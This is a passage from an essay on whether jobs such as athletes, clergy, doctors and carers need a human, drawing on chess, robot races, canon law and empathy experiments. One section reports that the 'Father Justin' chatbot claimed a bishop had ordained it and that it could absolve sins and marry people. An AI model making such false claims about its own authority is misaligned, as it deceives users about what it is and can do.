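This review works only if the reviewer recognises the flaw. It takes far less time than approving every prescription, and a separate machine might eventually do it better. Human reviewers would still be useful as long as people doubted that the machine was independent of the system it checked.

The other common argument for a signature is accountability. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as finding an answer. Judgment and context mostly concern how well the work is done, but accountability matters even if the machine is rarely wrong, because a patient who suffers harm needs someone to explain what happened and pay compensation. However, a company can pay compensation and usually has more money than a doctor, and a doctor who signs without checking anything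 can't explain much about what happened.

Some people may still feel that a professional with a career to lose takes more care. That is a good reason to want the professional to do the work, or at least check it properly, but a weak reason to want only their signature. If machines were reliably better, a signature on every decision would mainly satisfy the law and reassure patients who want a person involved.

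### The work without the licence

Researchers can test a machine's diagnoses without giving it a licence, by comparing its answers on old patient records with what the patients were later found to have. In Utah, doctors already grade a machine's prescription renewals one by one.

Therapy is harder to measure, but a randomized trial can do it. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to a chatbot called Therabot or a waiting list. Symptoms improved more in the chatbot group. The automation milestones would require a comparison with human therapists, which this trial did not make but a similar trial could.

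Both milestones therefore still cover doctors and therapists under the aspect reading of ESPAI's exclusion clause. Most of the work of therapy counts toward them, even in a state that bans machines from providing it.

The 2019 wording from Zhang and colleagues excludes legally restricted tasks entirely. It would work less well here because the list of tasks would depend on the state and the year. A forecaster might have to exclude prescription renewals in 2025, include them for Utah in 2026, and exclude them again if the state let Doctronic's agreement lapse.

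## Athletes and clergy

A legislature could license machine doctors, but it could not make a machine an Olympic sprinter or a Catholic priest, because sports federations and churches decide for themselves who may compete and who can perform a rite. Athletes and clergy are the strongest cases of a constitutive requirement. By the rules of the practice, a machine has not won the race or celebrated Mass even if it covers the distance faster or pronounces every word correctly.

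### Chess after the engines

Chess comes close to a natural experiment on whether people still want to watch humans play once machines play better. Chess programs have clearly outplayed the best humans for about twenty years. They are free and run on an ordinary phone, and no law protects grandmasters from them. Spectators who only wanted good moves would have had little reason to keep watching people.

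Chess ratings show how large the gap is. If an engine's rating is *D* points above a human's, the human's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)).

The best chess engines are rated above 3,600, and no human has ever reached 2,900. The comparison is rough because engines earn their ratings mostly against each other. But even a gap of 700 points gives the human an expected score of 0.017 per game, or about a quarter of a point in a 14-game match. That is equivalent to one draw every two matches.

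Professional chess has continued anyway. In November 2026 the reigning champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, began a 14-game title match in Geneva against Javokhir Sindarov, a match Defector previewed in *It's Time To Find Out If Gukesh Dommaraju Is Still A Champion* (2026). The prize fund is $2.5 million, according to Kommersant's *Матч за титул чемпиона мира в Сингапуре* (2026). A player earns $200,000 for each win, and the two split the rest equally unless the match goes to a tie-break.

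Prize money is an imperfect measure of demand. Garry Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played for 3 million dollars in 1990, before engines could beat them, and that sum was worth far more than 2.5 million is today. But Cold War rivalry and the luck of finding sponsors also affected prize funds, so the fall may have little to do with engines. Interest in playing chess has meanwhile grown enormously. Chess.com passed 100 million members in December 2022, helped by the pandemic and a popular television series. Engines have their own championships, with better chess and much smaller audiences. This is good evidence that superior machines did not end the demand for human chess, though it doesn't show how large the demand would have been without them.

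Machines now do some of the work of covering a chess match. The official broadcast of the 2026 match has human commentators, including the grandmasters Peter Svidler and Peter Leko, but it also uses AI to predict moves and estimate each player's winning chances, according to ChessBase's *World-class commentary meets cutting-edge technology at Salesforce FIDE World Championship Match* (2026). Viewers no longer need a grandmaster to tell them who is ahead, but they still want to see whether a tired player with five minutes left will find the winning move, which is interesting only because the player might miss it.

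A chess player who gets help from an engine is cheating. In 2019, officials at a tournament in Strasbourg caught the grandmaster Igors Rausis using a phone in a toilet. The International Chess Federation, FIDE, banned him for six years and revoked his grandmaster title. In Suits's terms, he had used efficient means that players agree to give up. An engine playing in his place would have made the same strong moves, but it would not have been a competitor.

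### Robots in a half-marathon

Legged machines have only recently faced a similar test in running. Beijing held its first half-marathon for humanoid robots in April 2025. Only six of the 21 robots finished, and many fell over or their heads came off, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A humanoid robot just beat the human world record* (2026). The winner took about 2 hours and 41 minutes.

A year later, more than 100 robots took part. The winner, built by the Chinese smartphone maker Honor, finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, less than a third of the previous winning time (ABC News, *Humanoid robot sprints to victory in Beijing, beating human half-marathon record*, 2026). It beat the human record, which the Ugandan runner Jacob Kiplimo had set in Lisbon the month before, by almost seven minutes (Yang and Li, *Robots outrun humans at Beijing half marathon*, 2026).

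The winner found its own way around the course. A remote-controlled robot of the same type finished sooner, in 48:19, according to The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026). It lost because the organisers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2, according to Globeistan's *Humanoid robot wins half marathon*. That raised its time to about 57:59.

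| Runner | Time |
|---|---|
| Winning robot, Beijing 2025 | 2:40:42 |
| Winning robot, Beijing 2026 | 50:26 |
| Fastest remote-controlled robot, Beijing 2026 | 48:19 (57:59 after the penalty) |
| Jacob Kiplimo, human record | 57:20 |

One of ESPAI's narrow milestones is a two-legged robot that beats the fastest human runners over five kilometres of city streets. The robot that won the 2026 race in Beijing would cover five kilometres in about 11:57 at its average pace there, faster than the human road record of 12:49. Robots have therefore either reached the milestone or come close enough that a single race could confirm it.

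None of this affected Kiplimo's record, which is for human runners. Motorcycles could already beat him easily, and giving the machine legs made the race more impressive as engineering but did not make it the same contest. People enjoy watching the robots. Sun Zhigang, a spectator at both races, said he had never imagined robots surpassing humans. Robot racing might one day take viewers and sponsors from athletics, as a new sport or a good television series might. Athletes could then lose income even though no robot had replaced them in a race.

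### Officials are different

Sports organizations have been much more willing to automate officiating. Wimbledon replaced all its line judges with an electronic system in 2025, after 147 years of human calls. Cameras track the ball and a recorded voice calls "out". Major League Baseball introduced a more limited system in 2026. A human umpire still calls every pitch a ball or a strike, but the batter, pitcher or catcher can immediately challenge the call, and cameras then decide it. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the challenge fails.

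A line judge's call is official, like a verdict. A spectator who shouts "out" may be right, but the point continues. Wimbledon has given these calls to a machine, which shows that an official status does not always need a human. The change was possible because players mainly want correct calls, and few of them care who or what makes them. Unlike players, line judges are not trying to overcome an unnecessary obstacle, so an easier and more accurate way to see where the ball landed improves the match.

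The remaining complaints are mostly about performance. During a fourth-round match at Wimbledon in 2025, an operator accidentally switched off the tracking on part of the court, and the system missed a ball that was clearly out. The umpire ordered the players to replay the point. The club apologised and changed the system so that operators could no longer switch off the tracking during a match. Fixing the system was enough because the players wanted a correct call.

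Baseball is a less clear case. Catchers practise "framing", which means catching a borderline pitch so that it looks like a strike to the umpire. This skill would be worthless if cameras called every pitch. The challenge system corrects some of the worst mistakes but leaves room for framing. Some fans and players evidently regard the umpire's fallible judgment as part of the game, so they have a reason to keep a human even when a machine is more accurate.

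### Rites that need a priest

Clergy perform rites, preach, counsel people and run congregations. The requirement for a human is strongest for rites, and Catholic law defines it with unusual precision.

Under canon 900 of the Catholic Church's *Code of Canon Law*, only a validly ordained priest can celebrate the Eucharist, the rite in which Catholics believe bread and wine become the body and blood of Christ. Canon 899 describes the celebration as an action of Christ himself, through the priest. Canon 1024 restricts valid ordination to baptised males.

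A machine would fail at an earlier step, baptism, which canon 864 restricts to a person who has not yet been baptised. If a machine is not a person, it cannot be baptised, so it cannot be ordained or celebrate the Eucharist. Each status depends on the one before, as in Searle's chain from noises to a marriage.

Canon law also separates what is valid from what is licit, or permitted. A priest may normally celebrate Mass only once a day. If he celebrates a second Mass without a good reason, he breaks the rule, but the Mass is still valid. If a layperson says the same words over the same bread, the Church teaches that the bread does not change. The daily limit regulates something priests can already do, while ordination is part of what makes the act a Mass. Reciting the text more clearly or from perfect memory would not help a machine meet the ordination requirement.

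Other parts of a priest's work with the sacraments are less restricted. Designated lay people may hand out communion once a priest has consecrated it. Only a priest can validly anoint the sick, and he must use his own hand unless a grave reason justifies an instrument. A robotic arm that a priest guided to anoint a patient in an isolation ward might count as an instrument, but a robot that anointed the patient by itself would replace the priest, which the rule does not allow.

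Baptism has a much wider rule for emergencies. Under the Holy See's canon 861, "any person with the right intention" may baptise if no ordained minister is available. A nurse can baptise a dying newborn by pouring water and saying the correct words, even if she is not a Christian. A robot could also pour the water and say the words, but it would meet the rule only if it were a person with the right intention. Someone who believed that machines were persons with intentions could argue that they qualify, although the rule's drafters were surely not thinking of machines. That argument would not work for the Eucharist, where being a person with the right intention is not enough.

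### Robots that preach

Some religious communities use robots, mostly for work outside the sacraments. The best known is Mindar, an android in the form of the Buddhist deity of mercy, which began preaching at Kodaiji Temple in Kyoto in 2019. It gives a 25-minute sermon on the Heart Sutra. In 2017 a robot called BlessU-2 read blessings in five languages at a Lutheran church in Wittenberg. Another, SanTO, offers Catholics encouragement from the Bible. Its makers promised that it would also listen to confessions, but under Catholic law only a priest can absolve anyone.

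Robots like these let researchers test whether worshippers respond differently to the same message when a machine delivers it. *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (2023), by Jackson, Yam and colleagues, reports three such studies.

The first study took place at Kodaiji, where Mindar and a human preacher gave sermons in neighbouring buildings. The researchers surveyed visitors as they left and excluded those who had come specifically to see the robot, which left 398 people. Each visitor received 1,000 yen, about eight dollars, and could donate any part of it to the temple. Sixty-eight percent of those who heard Mindar donated something, compared with 80 percent of those who heard the human.

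But visitors chose which sermon to attend, and only 39 percent of Mindar's audience believed in God, compared with 62 percent of the human preacher's. The gap in donations remained after the researchers adjusted for religious belief and earlier donations, but the audiences may also have differed in unmeasured ways. The sermons also differed, and Mindar's had special effects.

The second study, at a Taoist temple in Singapore, dealt with both problems. The researchers randomly assigned each day to a robot or a human preacher, and both gave the same sermon from the *Tao Te Ching*. The 239 participants received five Singapore dollars each. In the researchers' statistical model, those who heard the robot donated about 27 percent less. Fewer of them agreed to hand out flyers for the temple, and they were slightly less willing to pass on the sermon's message. However, the study lasted only two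 weeks, and the analysis treats visitors as independent even though everyone who came on the same day heard the same preacher. A few unusual days could therefore have affected the result more than the number of participants suggests.

The third study came close to testing the effect of disclosure alone. The researchers showed 274 American Christians the same written sermon, which Jackson had written himself, and told some that a preacher had written it and others that an AI had. The participants then imagined hearing it at their own place of worship and rated how committed they would feel. On a ten-point scale, the average was 6.41 among those told a preacher wrote it and 5.41 among those told an AI did. Ratings of the author's credibility differed more, at 7.55 and 4.40.

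Jackson and colleagues explain these results with a theory about how people decide whom to learn from. Someone who says that a blue mushroom is safe is more convincing after eating one, because it would harm them if the claim were false. Similarly, a celibate priest gives up family life, which only a sincere believer would be likely to do. A robot has no family life to give up, and few people think it believes anything. In the online study, people thought the AI had much less of a mind than the human author, and this largely accounted for the gap in credibility.

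The explanation is plausible, but it would make the effect less permanent than a rule of canon law, because people who came to think of machines as having minds might also come to trust their sermons. So far, even participants who tended to see robots as humanlike found them less credible than human preachers. The effects were also moderate. Most of Mindar's listeners still gave money, and the robot did not significantly change donations among visitors who had a low opinion of human preachers.

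### Pope Leo and "Father Justin"

Pope Leo XIV (2026), in *Audience with the Clergy of the Diocese of Rome*, asked priests to resist the temptation to prepare homilies, or sermons, with AI. He argued that the brain, like a muscle, weakens without use, and that giving a true homily means sharing the faith, but "AI will never be able to share the faith!" He added that people want to see the priest's own faith and his experience of knowing and loving Christ.

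The argument about the brain is a reason for priests to practise writing, and it would apply equally to lawyers. The argument about faith concerns what a homily is. If a homily is a believer's testimony, a machine without faith can produce the text of one but cannot give one. The case of a believing priest who reads out an AI-written text is less clear. He may mean every word, as he presumably does when he reads centuries-old prayers written by other people. But the congregation would be hearing less about his own experience than they thought, and some would probably mind if they found out.

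Catholic Answers, an American organisation that explains and defends Catholic teaching, discovered how sensitive the distinction is when it gave a chatbot the role of a priest. It launched "Father Justin" on 23 April 2024 as a bearded man in clerical dress. It had tested the character for six months, according to Church Times' *Avatar priest ‘unfrocked’ after online blunders* (2024). The reporter Gina Christian (2024) writes that an English professor, Katie Conrad, got the chatbot to claim that a bishop had ordained it and that it could hear her confession, absolve her and marry her. Christian also reports that the chatbot told journalists it could forgive sins, but when they asked it directly to hear a confession, it refused and told them to find a local priest.

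The chatbot also approved of baptising a baby in the sports drink Gatorade, although Canon 849 requires true water, according to International Business Times UK's *Catholic Org 'Defrocks' AI Priest 'Fr. Justin'*. Within about a day of the launch, Catholic Answers withdrew the priest character and announced that it would return as a layman called Justin. The organisation's president, Christopher Check, said that it would not call this laicisation, or removal from the clergy, "because he never was a real priest!"

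The Gatorade answer was an ordinary mistake that a better model would not make. A better model would also explain that it is not a priest instead of claiming to absolve sins, since no improvement could make that claim true. Catholic Answers solved the problem by removing the title and the clerical collar and keeping the part that answers questions. A layman can explain what the Church teaches about baptism, and so can software that has the facts right.

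### Could communities change the rules?

One objection is that all these requirements are conventions. FIDE could vote to let engines play for the world championship, and a church could rewrite its rules on ordination. Machines could then become champions or priests without further technical progress.

Chess has tried something like this. In 1988 the computer Deep Thought entered a tournament in Long Beach, California, beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen and shared first place with the English grandmaster Tony Miles. The prize money went to humans. Machines could enter some human events then because they were interesting opponents that might lose. As engines improved, players lost interest in sharing tournaments with them, and the chess community revised its conventions to exclude machines more firmly.

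If FIDE admitted chess engines to the world championship now, an engine would soon hold the title. People would probably set up another title for humans and care about that one instead. The same would happen if motorcycles could enter the marathon. The rule excluding machines is a convention, but people have a lasting reason to keep it, because they want to know which person is best.

According to the Holy See's *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, the Church considers itself bound by Christ's choice of men as apostles, so it cannot ordain women. It therefore denies that this rule is a convention. It accepts that some other requirements can vary, such as celibacy. Priests in the Latin Church are normally celibate, but Eastern Catholic churches have ordained married men for centuries.

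An outsider may reply that the Church decides which rules bind it and could decide differently, as other churches have. The Church of England ordained its first women priests in 1994, after long arguments about scripture, tradition and whether God could call women to the priesthood. As with women on juries, the case for ordaining them did not rest on new evidence of ability. A campaign to ordain machines would first have to persuade believers that God could call a machine to the priesthood.

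Some religious communities might accept this, particularly those without a tradition of ordained priests. Others would refuse. A Catholic who believes that only an ordained man can consecrate the bread would not change their mind because a neighbouring church used a robot. The objection is right that these requirements could end, but that does not make them weak. Wimbledon gave up its line judges easily because few players wanted the calls to come from people. A church that believes a rite comes from God has much less room to compromise, and the quality of the machine would hardly affect its decision.

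### What remains of each job

Almost everything that makes a sprinter's job worth paying for depends on the sprinter being human. Without that requirement, the job is mainly to cover a track quickly, which a motorcycle already does better. A machine could also give interviews and advertise shoes, but companies pay sprinters to do these things because they won races against other people.

A priest's remainder is much larger. Suppose a parish priest works 50 hours a week and spends ten of them on Mass, confession and other rites that only he can perform. He spends the other 40 preparing sermons, visiting the sick, comforting the bereaved, teaching couples about marriage, keeping the baptismal register and arranging roof repairs. Machines could plausibly do all the paperwork and write good sermons, and may one day give better advice than most priests. People dispute whether a machine can preach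 or comfort in the full sense, but a forecaster can still compare its words and their effects with a priest's.

On the aspect reading, the priest's job becomes automatable when machines do those 40 hours of work better than he does. A machine that replaced him might balance the parish's accounts, maintain the church roof and answer every call at night, but the parish would have no Mass, which the Church calls "the summit and source of all worship and Christian life".

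## Care work and the preference for a human

If care work still needs humans once machines can do it well, the main reason will be that people want a human. No church or sports federation decides who may feed a toddler or sit with a widow, and a toddler can be fed by a person or a machine. Nurses and therapists do need licences, but legislators could change those rules. Researchers have begun to measure how common the preference for a human is, and whether people act on it when a machine is cheaper or quicker.

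### Which jobs Americans would give to machines

In *Performance or Principle*, Friis and Riley (2025) asked 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations. Each person rated ten occupations chosen at random, for a total of 23,570 ratings. Respondents read each occupation's official title and description from the O\*NET database and said whether AI should assist with the job's core tasks or fully automate them, given what AI can do now. They then answered again after imagining AI that "can outperform humans in core tasks in this job" at much lower cost (quoted in Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026, *Morally Repugnant AI?*). The second scenario is close to FAOL, but these respondents judged whether anyone should use such machines, while ESPAI respondents estimated when the machines could exist.

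In SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), most respondents supported fully automating 30 percent of occupations with current AI. With better and cheaper AI, that rose to 58 percent, or about 548 of the 940 occupations, so resistance to automating the additional 266 or so was mostly about AI's performance. Support for AI as an assistant was much higher, at about 94 percent with current AI and nearly 96 percent with advanced AI.

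Friis and Riley asked respondents to rate seven statements about moral repugnance from 1 to 7, in order to identify jobs that people think it wrong to automate however well the machine performs. One statement is that the job should stay off-limits to machines "no matter how advanced AI becomes", which is close to asking about identical output. Another is that the respondent would feel betrayed to find out that AI was doing the job, which is close to the disclosure test. Friis and Riley classed an occupation as morally repugnant to automate if the whole 95 percent confidence interval for its average score lay above 4, the midpoint of the scale.

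About 12 percent of occupations (about 113) met that standard. Average scores were 5.91 for clergy, 5.86 for childcare workers, 5.64 for marriage and family therapists, 5.62 for administrative law judges and 5.52 for athletes. Funeral directors and artists also met it. File clerks, by contrast, scored 2.17. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* lists caregiving, emotional labor, public speaking and spiritual leadership as common features of the protected jobs.

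The 12 percent combines several reasons for requiring a human. Church rules already bar machines from being priests, sports rules bar them from races, and many people think it is wrong for a machine to judge a person. Childcare has no comparable barrier, so its high score is better evidence that people prefer a human for its own sake.

Another 30 percent or so of occupations have neither majority support for automation nor a clear moral objection to it. They include nuclear reactor operators, sports medicine physicians and bakers. Some respondents may have doubted that a machine could run a reactor more safely. Others may have wanted to protect bakers' income without preferring bread made by a human.

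The 12 percent also depends on the size of the survey. Each occupation received only about 25 ratings. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 1.5, the confidence interval would extend about

1.96 × 1.5 / √25 ≈ 0.6

on either side of the average, so an occupation would need an average of about 4.6 to count as repugnant. With 100 ratings each, 4.3 would be enough. A larger survey would probably move some occupations out of the middle group, though some of them would turn out to be acceptable to automate.

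Averages also hide disagreement. Childcare scored 5.86, but a sizeable minority of parents could still be happy to hire a robot nanny, and a robot nanny company needs only some parents as customers. Friis and Riley asked respondents what society should allow in general, not about their own jobs. Riley suspects that people may become less comfortable with automation once it starts.

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that most people do not oppose using AI, but that most of those who do say they would keep their moral objection even if AI proved beneficial. But people who have never used a machine that does the job well may be bad at predicting how they would react to one.

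### The same words under two labels

Respondents to a survey about whole occupations have to imagine the machine's work for themselves, but an experiment can give people the same work and vary only whether they believe a human or a machine produced it.

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, had people describe a complicated situation in their lives. Each person then received a reply from a human or an AI, labeled, sometimes falsely, as human or AI. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did, but people felt less heard when they believed the reply came from an AI. The two effects roughly cancelled out. With accurate labels, people felt equally heard by humans and AI, according to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*.

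The hand-knitted jumper had a quality *q* and a bonus *b* for being human work. In those terms, Yin and colleagues found that

*q*(machine) ≈ *q*(human) + *b*.

The bonus was real but small enough for better writing to make up for it. If AI replies have improved since then and the bonus has stayed the same, honestly labelled AI replies would now be ahead.

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 people in all. An AI wrote every reply, and only the label differed. In one study, 725 participants described a recent emotional experience, then waited 60 seconds for a reply they believed was being written by either an AI or another participant. Those who thought a person had replied rated the reply as more empathetic, with an effect size of *d* = 0.34, which is the gap between the two groups' averages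 divided by the typical spread of individual ratings.

A more intuitive measure is how often a random person in the "human" group would give a higher rating than a random person in the "AI" group. If ratings follow a bell curve, the answer is

Φ(*d* / √2) = Φ(0.24) ≈ 0.60,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With no label effect it would be 0.50. The label therefore matters, but plenty of people with an AI-labelled reply felt more empathy in it than people with a human-labelled one.

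Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.*, repeated this study with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found a somewhat larger effect of 0.47. Both groups rated the replies as very empathetic, with averages of 9.2 out of ten for the human label and 8.5 for the AI label. The sample was much smaller, at 272 people, after Zhao excluded 76 of the 348 recruits, mostly for failing an attention check.

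The effect depends on the kind of empathy. Rubin and colleagues instructed the AI to emphasise understanding the person's feelings, sharing them, or caring about the person. Replies that emphasised understanding got almost the same ratings whether they were labelled as human or AI, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*. Replies that emphasised sharing or caring got higher ratings when labelled as human. This fits Susskind's distinction between understanding a feeling and having it. Many people seem willing to believe that a machine understands them but not that it cares about them.

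Even a little AI involvement can remove the bonus. In Rubin and colleagues' studies, people rated a reply lower if they suspected that AI had helped the human who supposedly wrote it. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, about 1,050 people read medical advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI, or a human working with AI. They rated advice labelled as human more empathetic (*d* = 0.27) and more reliable (*d* = 0.28) than advice labelled as AI. Advice with the joint label was rated no higher than advice with the AI label. If a hospital adds a doctor's name to AI advice, patients may therefore trust it little more than advice from AI alone.

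All of these experiments used short texts from strangers, so they did not test the effects of touch, tone of voice or a long relationship with the responder. They also measured the effect of believing that a human cares, because no human wrote the responses in Rubin and colleagues' "human" groups.

### What people pay for a human maker

People give up nothing when they rate something. A few experiments on art and fiction have instead asked people to give up money or time, with conflicting results.

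The economist Alex Imas and Graelin Mandel invited people to bid for physical art prints, varying how much AI involvement the description mentioned and whether the print was the only copy or one of many. Imas reports in *What will be scarce?* that being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of human-made art but only 21 percent to the value of AI-generated art. Imas attributes the difference to people seeing anything an AI made as easy to reproduce, even when only one copy exists.

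The 44 percent is a premium for exclusivity, so it doesn't measure how much more people pay for human work in general. Imas argues that the human element is also part of the value of nurses, therapists and childcare workers. That may well be true, but the art experiment is weak evidence for it. Someone who buys the only copy of a print may enjoy it more because nobody else has one, but patients don't usually value a nurse for that reason.

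Care may still have its own kind of exclusivity. A nurse who spends an hour with one patient can't spend it with anyone else, so her attention shows that the patient is worth her time. An AI can talk to a million people at once. To test this idea, a study would have to vary how much the carer gives up to provide the attention, which the art auction did not do.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people the beginning of a short story, labelled as the work of a human or an AI. Those who saw the AI label judged the story more harshly, for example as more predictable and less authentic. But they spent as long reading as those who saw the human label, and were willing to give up as much of their pay and do as much dull transcription work to read the ending.

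People wanted different things from the story and the prints. A reader who wants to know how a story ends gets that from the text, whoever wrote it. Someone choosing a print for the living room may also want to tell visitors about the artist. Much care work is like the story, since a bedridden man who needs turning at 3 a.m. mainly wants to be turned. It is harder to say whether comfort is more like the story or the print, because comfort leaves nothing to show visitors.

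### What people do when they can choose

When people can choose whether a human or an AI comforts them, a modest majority choose the human. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies with 148 to 196 participants each. In the first three, participants imagined situations, such as finding that their father had died in his sleep, and chose each time between a reply from a human and one from an AI. In the fourth, they described six experiences of their own. Replies were accurately labeled as human or AI in all four studies.

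| Study | Participants | Share of choices for a human | Who wrote the human replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | 57.1% | Student research assistants |
| 2 | 196 | 57.8% | Student research assistants |
| 3 | 195 | 62.1% | Highly rated writers and trained crisis responders |
| 4 | 148 | 58.4% | Online participants |

In all four studies, people nevertheless rated the AI's replies higher than the human ones. The gap was almost 0.9 points on a seven-point scale in the first study, but only about 0.2 in the third, where the human replies were much better. Much of the AI's advantage therefore came from being compared with mediocre human writing. A hospice nurse with twenty years' experience might do better than any of these writers, and a grieving person's sister might do better still, even with a clumsier message.

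People also thought the AI had put more effort into its replies. This is a problem for the theory that human comfort is valuable because it takes effort to give. Wenger and colleagues found that perceived effort improved ratings, and mattered more for human replies, but the average stranger's two or three sentences did not seem to take much effort.

A human is often slower to reach than a chatbot. Rubin and colleagues offered people an immediate AI reply or a human one after a delay. According to Nautilus, 40 percent were willing to wait up to two years for the human, and the other 60 percent chose the chatbot. Some participants chose to wait even if the human would only read their story and not reply. Saying that one would wait two years is much easier than waiting, so the 60 percent's choice of an immediate reply is more informative than the others' stated willingness to wait.

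Price has a similar effect. In *Conversational AI or a human professional for mental health advice?*, Australian adults preferred professionals for trustworthiness and emotional support but strongly preferred AI for cost and ease of access. A person who would always choose a therapist at equal cost may therefore still use a chatbot. Let *c* be everything that the help costs its recipient, including money, waiting and embarrassment, measured in the same units as quality. The person chooses the human when

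*q*(human) + *b* − *c*(human) > *q*(machine) − *c*(machine).

As machines get cheaper and better, fewer people will meet this condition even if *b* never changes. Growing chatbot use therefore does not prove that people care less about human contact.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites a nationally representative US survey in which about a quarter of users had turned to AI for emotional support. Emotional support makes up roughly 3 percent of conversations on general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some evidence suggests that it works, at least briefly. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI chatbot be your friend* reports that a 15-minute conversation with a friendly chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did.

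This need not conflict with Friis and Riley's finding that Americans consider it repugnant to automate therapists. Someone can want therapists to stay human and still complain to a chatbot at midnight, when no therapist is available. Many users also end up seeking comfort from a machine without deciding to. Shi and colleagues give the example of a worker who asks for help with a tense email and ends up venting about a coworker. That worker has not chosen AI over a friend, so the conversation is weak evidence of which the worker would prefer.

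People may also accept AI for some tasks within a job but not others. Downes and colleagues interviewed academics and communications professionals about their own use of AI and found that they judged it task by task. One lecturer would let AI suggest key points for a lecture but not write the whole lecture, because then the lecture would not be her contribution. Patients might likewise accept a machine that schedules a nurse's visits but object to one that replaces the nurse.

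### Whether the preference weakens with use

The best evidence on this comes from *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026). In two experiments, participants said whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with a human or an AI. The researchers then assigned partners at random, so many participants did not get the one they wanted. After a five-minute text conversation, participants rated it and said whom they would choose next time. The final analysis covered 944 people, 529 of whom talked to an AI.

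People rated the AI's support above the human's only if they had chosen AI. This qualifies the earlier studies, in which everyone either received what they chose or had no choice. It also matters for automation because, if an employer replaces human carers with machines, many people receiving care will not have chosen them.

But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it again, including people who had wanted a human. Before the conversation, participants on average expected a human to be more supportive than the AI, but also considerably more judgmental. The five-minute conversation gave them some direct experience to compare with their expectation about support.

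A longer study, carried out with OpenAI, followed 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. Those assigned to discuss personal topics became less keen to discuss personal issues with a human, and their preference for AI rose.

| Assigned topic | Change in preference for a human | Change in preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | −10.3% | +11.6% |
| Open-ended | −5.4% | +9.5% |
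| Non-personal | Negligible | Negligible |

The group that discussed non-personal topics used the same system for the same time and hardly changed, so familiarity with chatbots is not enough to explain the shift. The study measured what people said they would prefer and didn't check whether they called their friends less often. Four weeks is also too short to show whether the shift continues, levels off or reverses when the novelty ends. The model was GPT-4o, which is now well behind the best systems.

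At least for conversation, then, the preference for a human is partly a habit that experience can change, so it would be a mistake to treat today's figure for *b* as permanent. Friis and Riley's repugnance scores may be more stable because they measure moral conviction, but nobody has yet tested this by asking people to rate childcare workers again after a month with a robot carer.

### Physical, emotional and relational care

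The experiments deal almost entirely with conversation, while much care work is lifting, washing and feeding. It helps to separate three parts of each job: the physical part, the emotional part (responding well to someone's feelings at the time), and the relational part (being a particular person they have come to know).

| Job | Physical part | Emotional part | Relational part |
|---|---|---|---|
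| Childcare | Feeding, changing, preventing accidents | Calming and encouraging a child | Being a familiar adult whom the child loves |
| Nursing | Injections, wound care, turning patients | Reassuring someone in pain | Brief for most hospital patients |
| Elder care | Washing, dressing, lifting, meals | Patience with confusion or shame | Often years of visits |
| Therapy | Almost none | Listening and responding | Trust built up over months |

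Most objections to robots doing the physical part of care work are about performance. A family that worries about a robot dropping their grandmother should worry less once robots drop people less often than carers do. Some people may prefer a machine for washing and toileting. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, participants expected humans to be more judgmental than machines, and this was the largest difference in their expectations. They were thinking about a conversation, but a man who hates his daughter-in-law seeing him naked may also expect less judgment if a machine bathes him.

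Existing care robots mostly do narrower work than a carer. Lifting machines help staff move residents from bed to chair. Paro, a robotic seal that moves and makes sounds when someone strokes it, gives people with dementia something to hold and talk to. Its nearest equivalent is a pet, so a resident's fondness for it is not evidence that they would accept a robot nurse.

The label experiments fit therapy better than any other job, because most of the work is conversation. Chatbots such as Woebot already teach people to identify their feelings and manage anxiety, and they reduce symptoms in the short term, according to *The Digital Mirror*, a review of AI in mental health. This is mostly the emotional part of therapy and the part that relies on understanding. Some clients want a therapist to care whether they recover, and Rubin and colleagues found that people are reluctant to credit a machine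 with that kind of care.

Some evidence that patients prefer humans reflects the limits of older technology. In *Patients prefer human psychiatrists over chatbots* (Arbanas, Periša and colleagues, 2025), 89 psychiatric patients in Croatia and Bosnia and Herzegovina put questions to psychiatrists, pharmacists and two chatbots, and were most satisfied with the psychiatrists. But this was in October 2023, and the answers differed in quality as well as source, so the result may only mean that the psychiatrists gave better answers.

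In childcare, the parents usually hold the preference for a human, though the child receives the care. A six-month-old, for example, is too young to have a preference. The parents might predict that a child raised partly by machines will grow up lonely or strange. This objection is performance-based and would take many years to test. Or they might want a person to love their child, whatever the effect on the child's development. Elder care can raise the same problem when a resident with advanced dementia can't tell a person from a machine but the family insists on a person.

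The relational part has the least evidence. Wenger and colleagues acknowledge that they compared an AI with a human stranger, and that a friend might do better. They add that the comparison should also include an AI that someone has talked to for years. Over a long relationship, people may become attached to a particular carer without preferring human carers in general, just as Taylor Swift's fans want to hear her rather than any human singer. A woman whose favorite carer retires loses that relationship even if another human takes over. For automation, the question that matters is whether she would then rather start again with a new person or with a machine that remembers everything she told the old carer.

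### An aspect of care or the service itself

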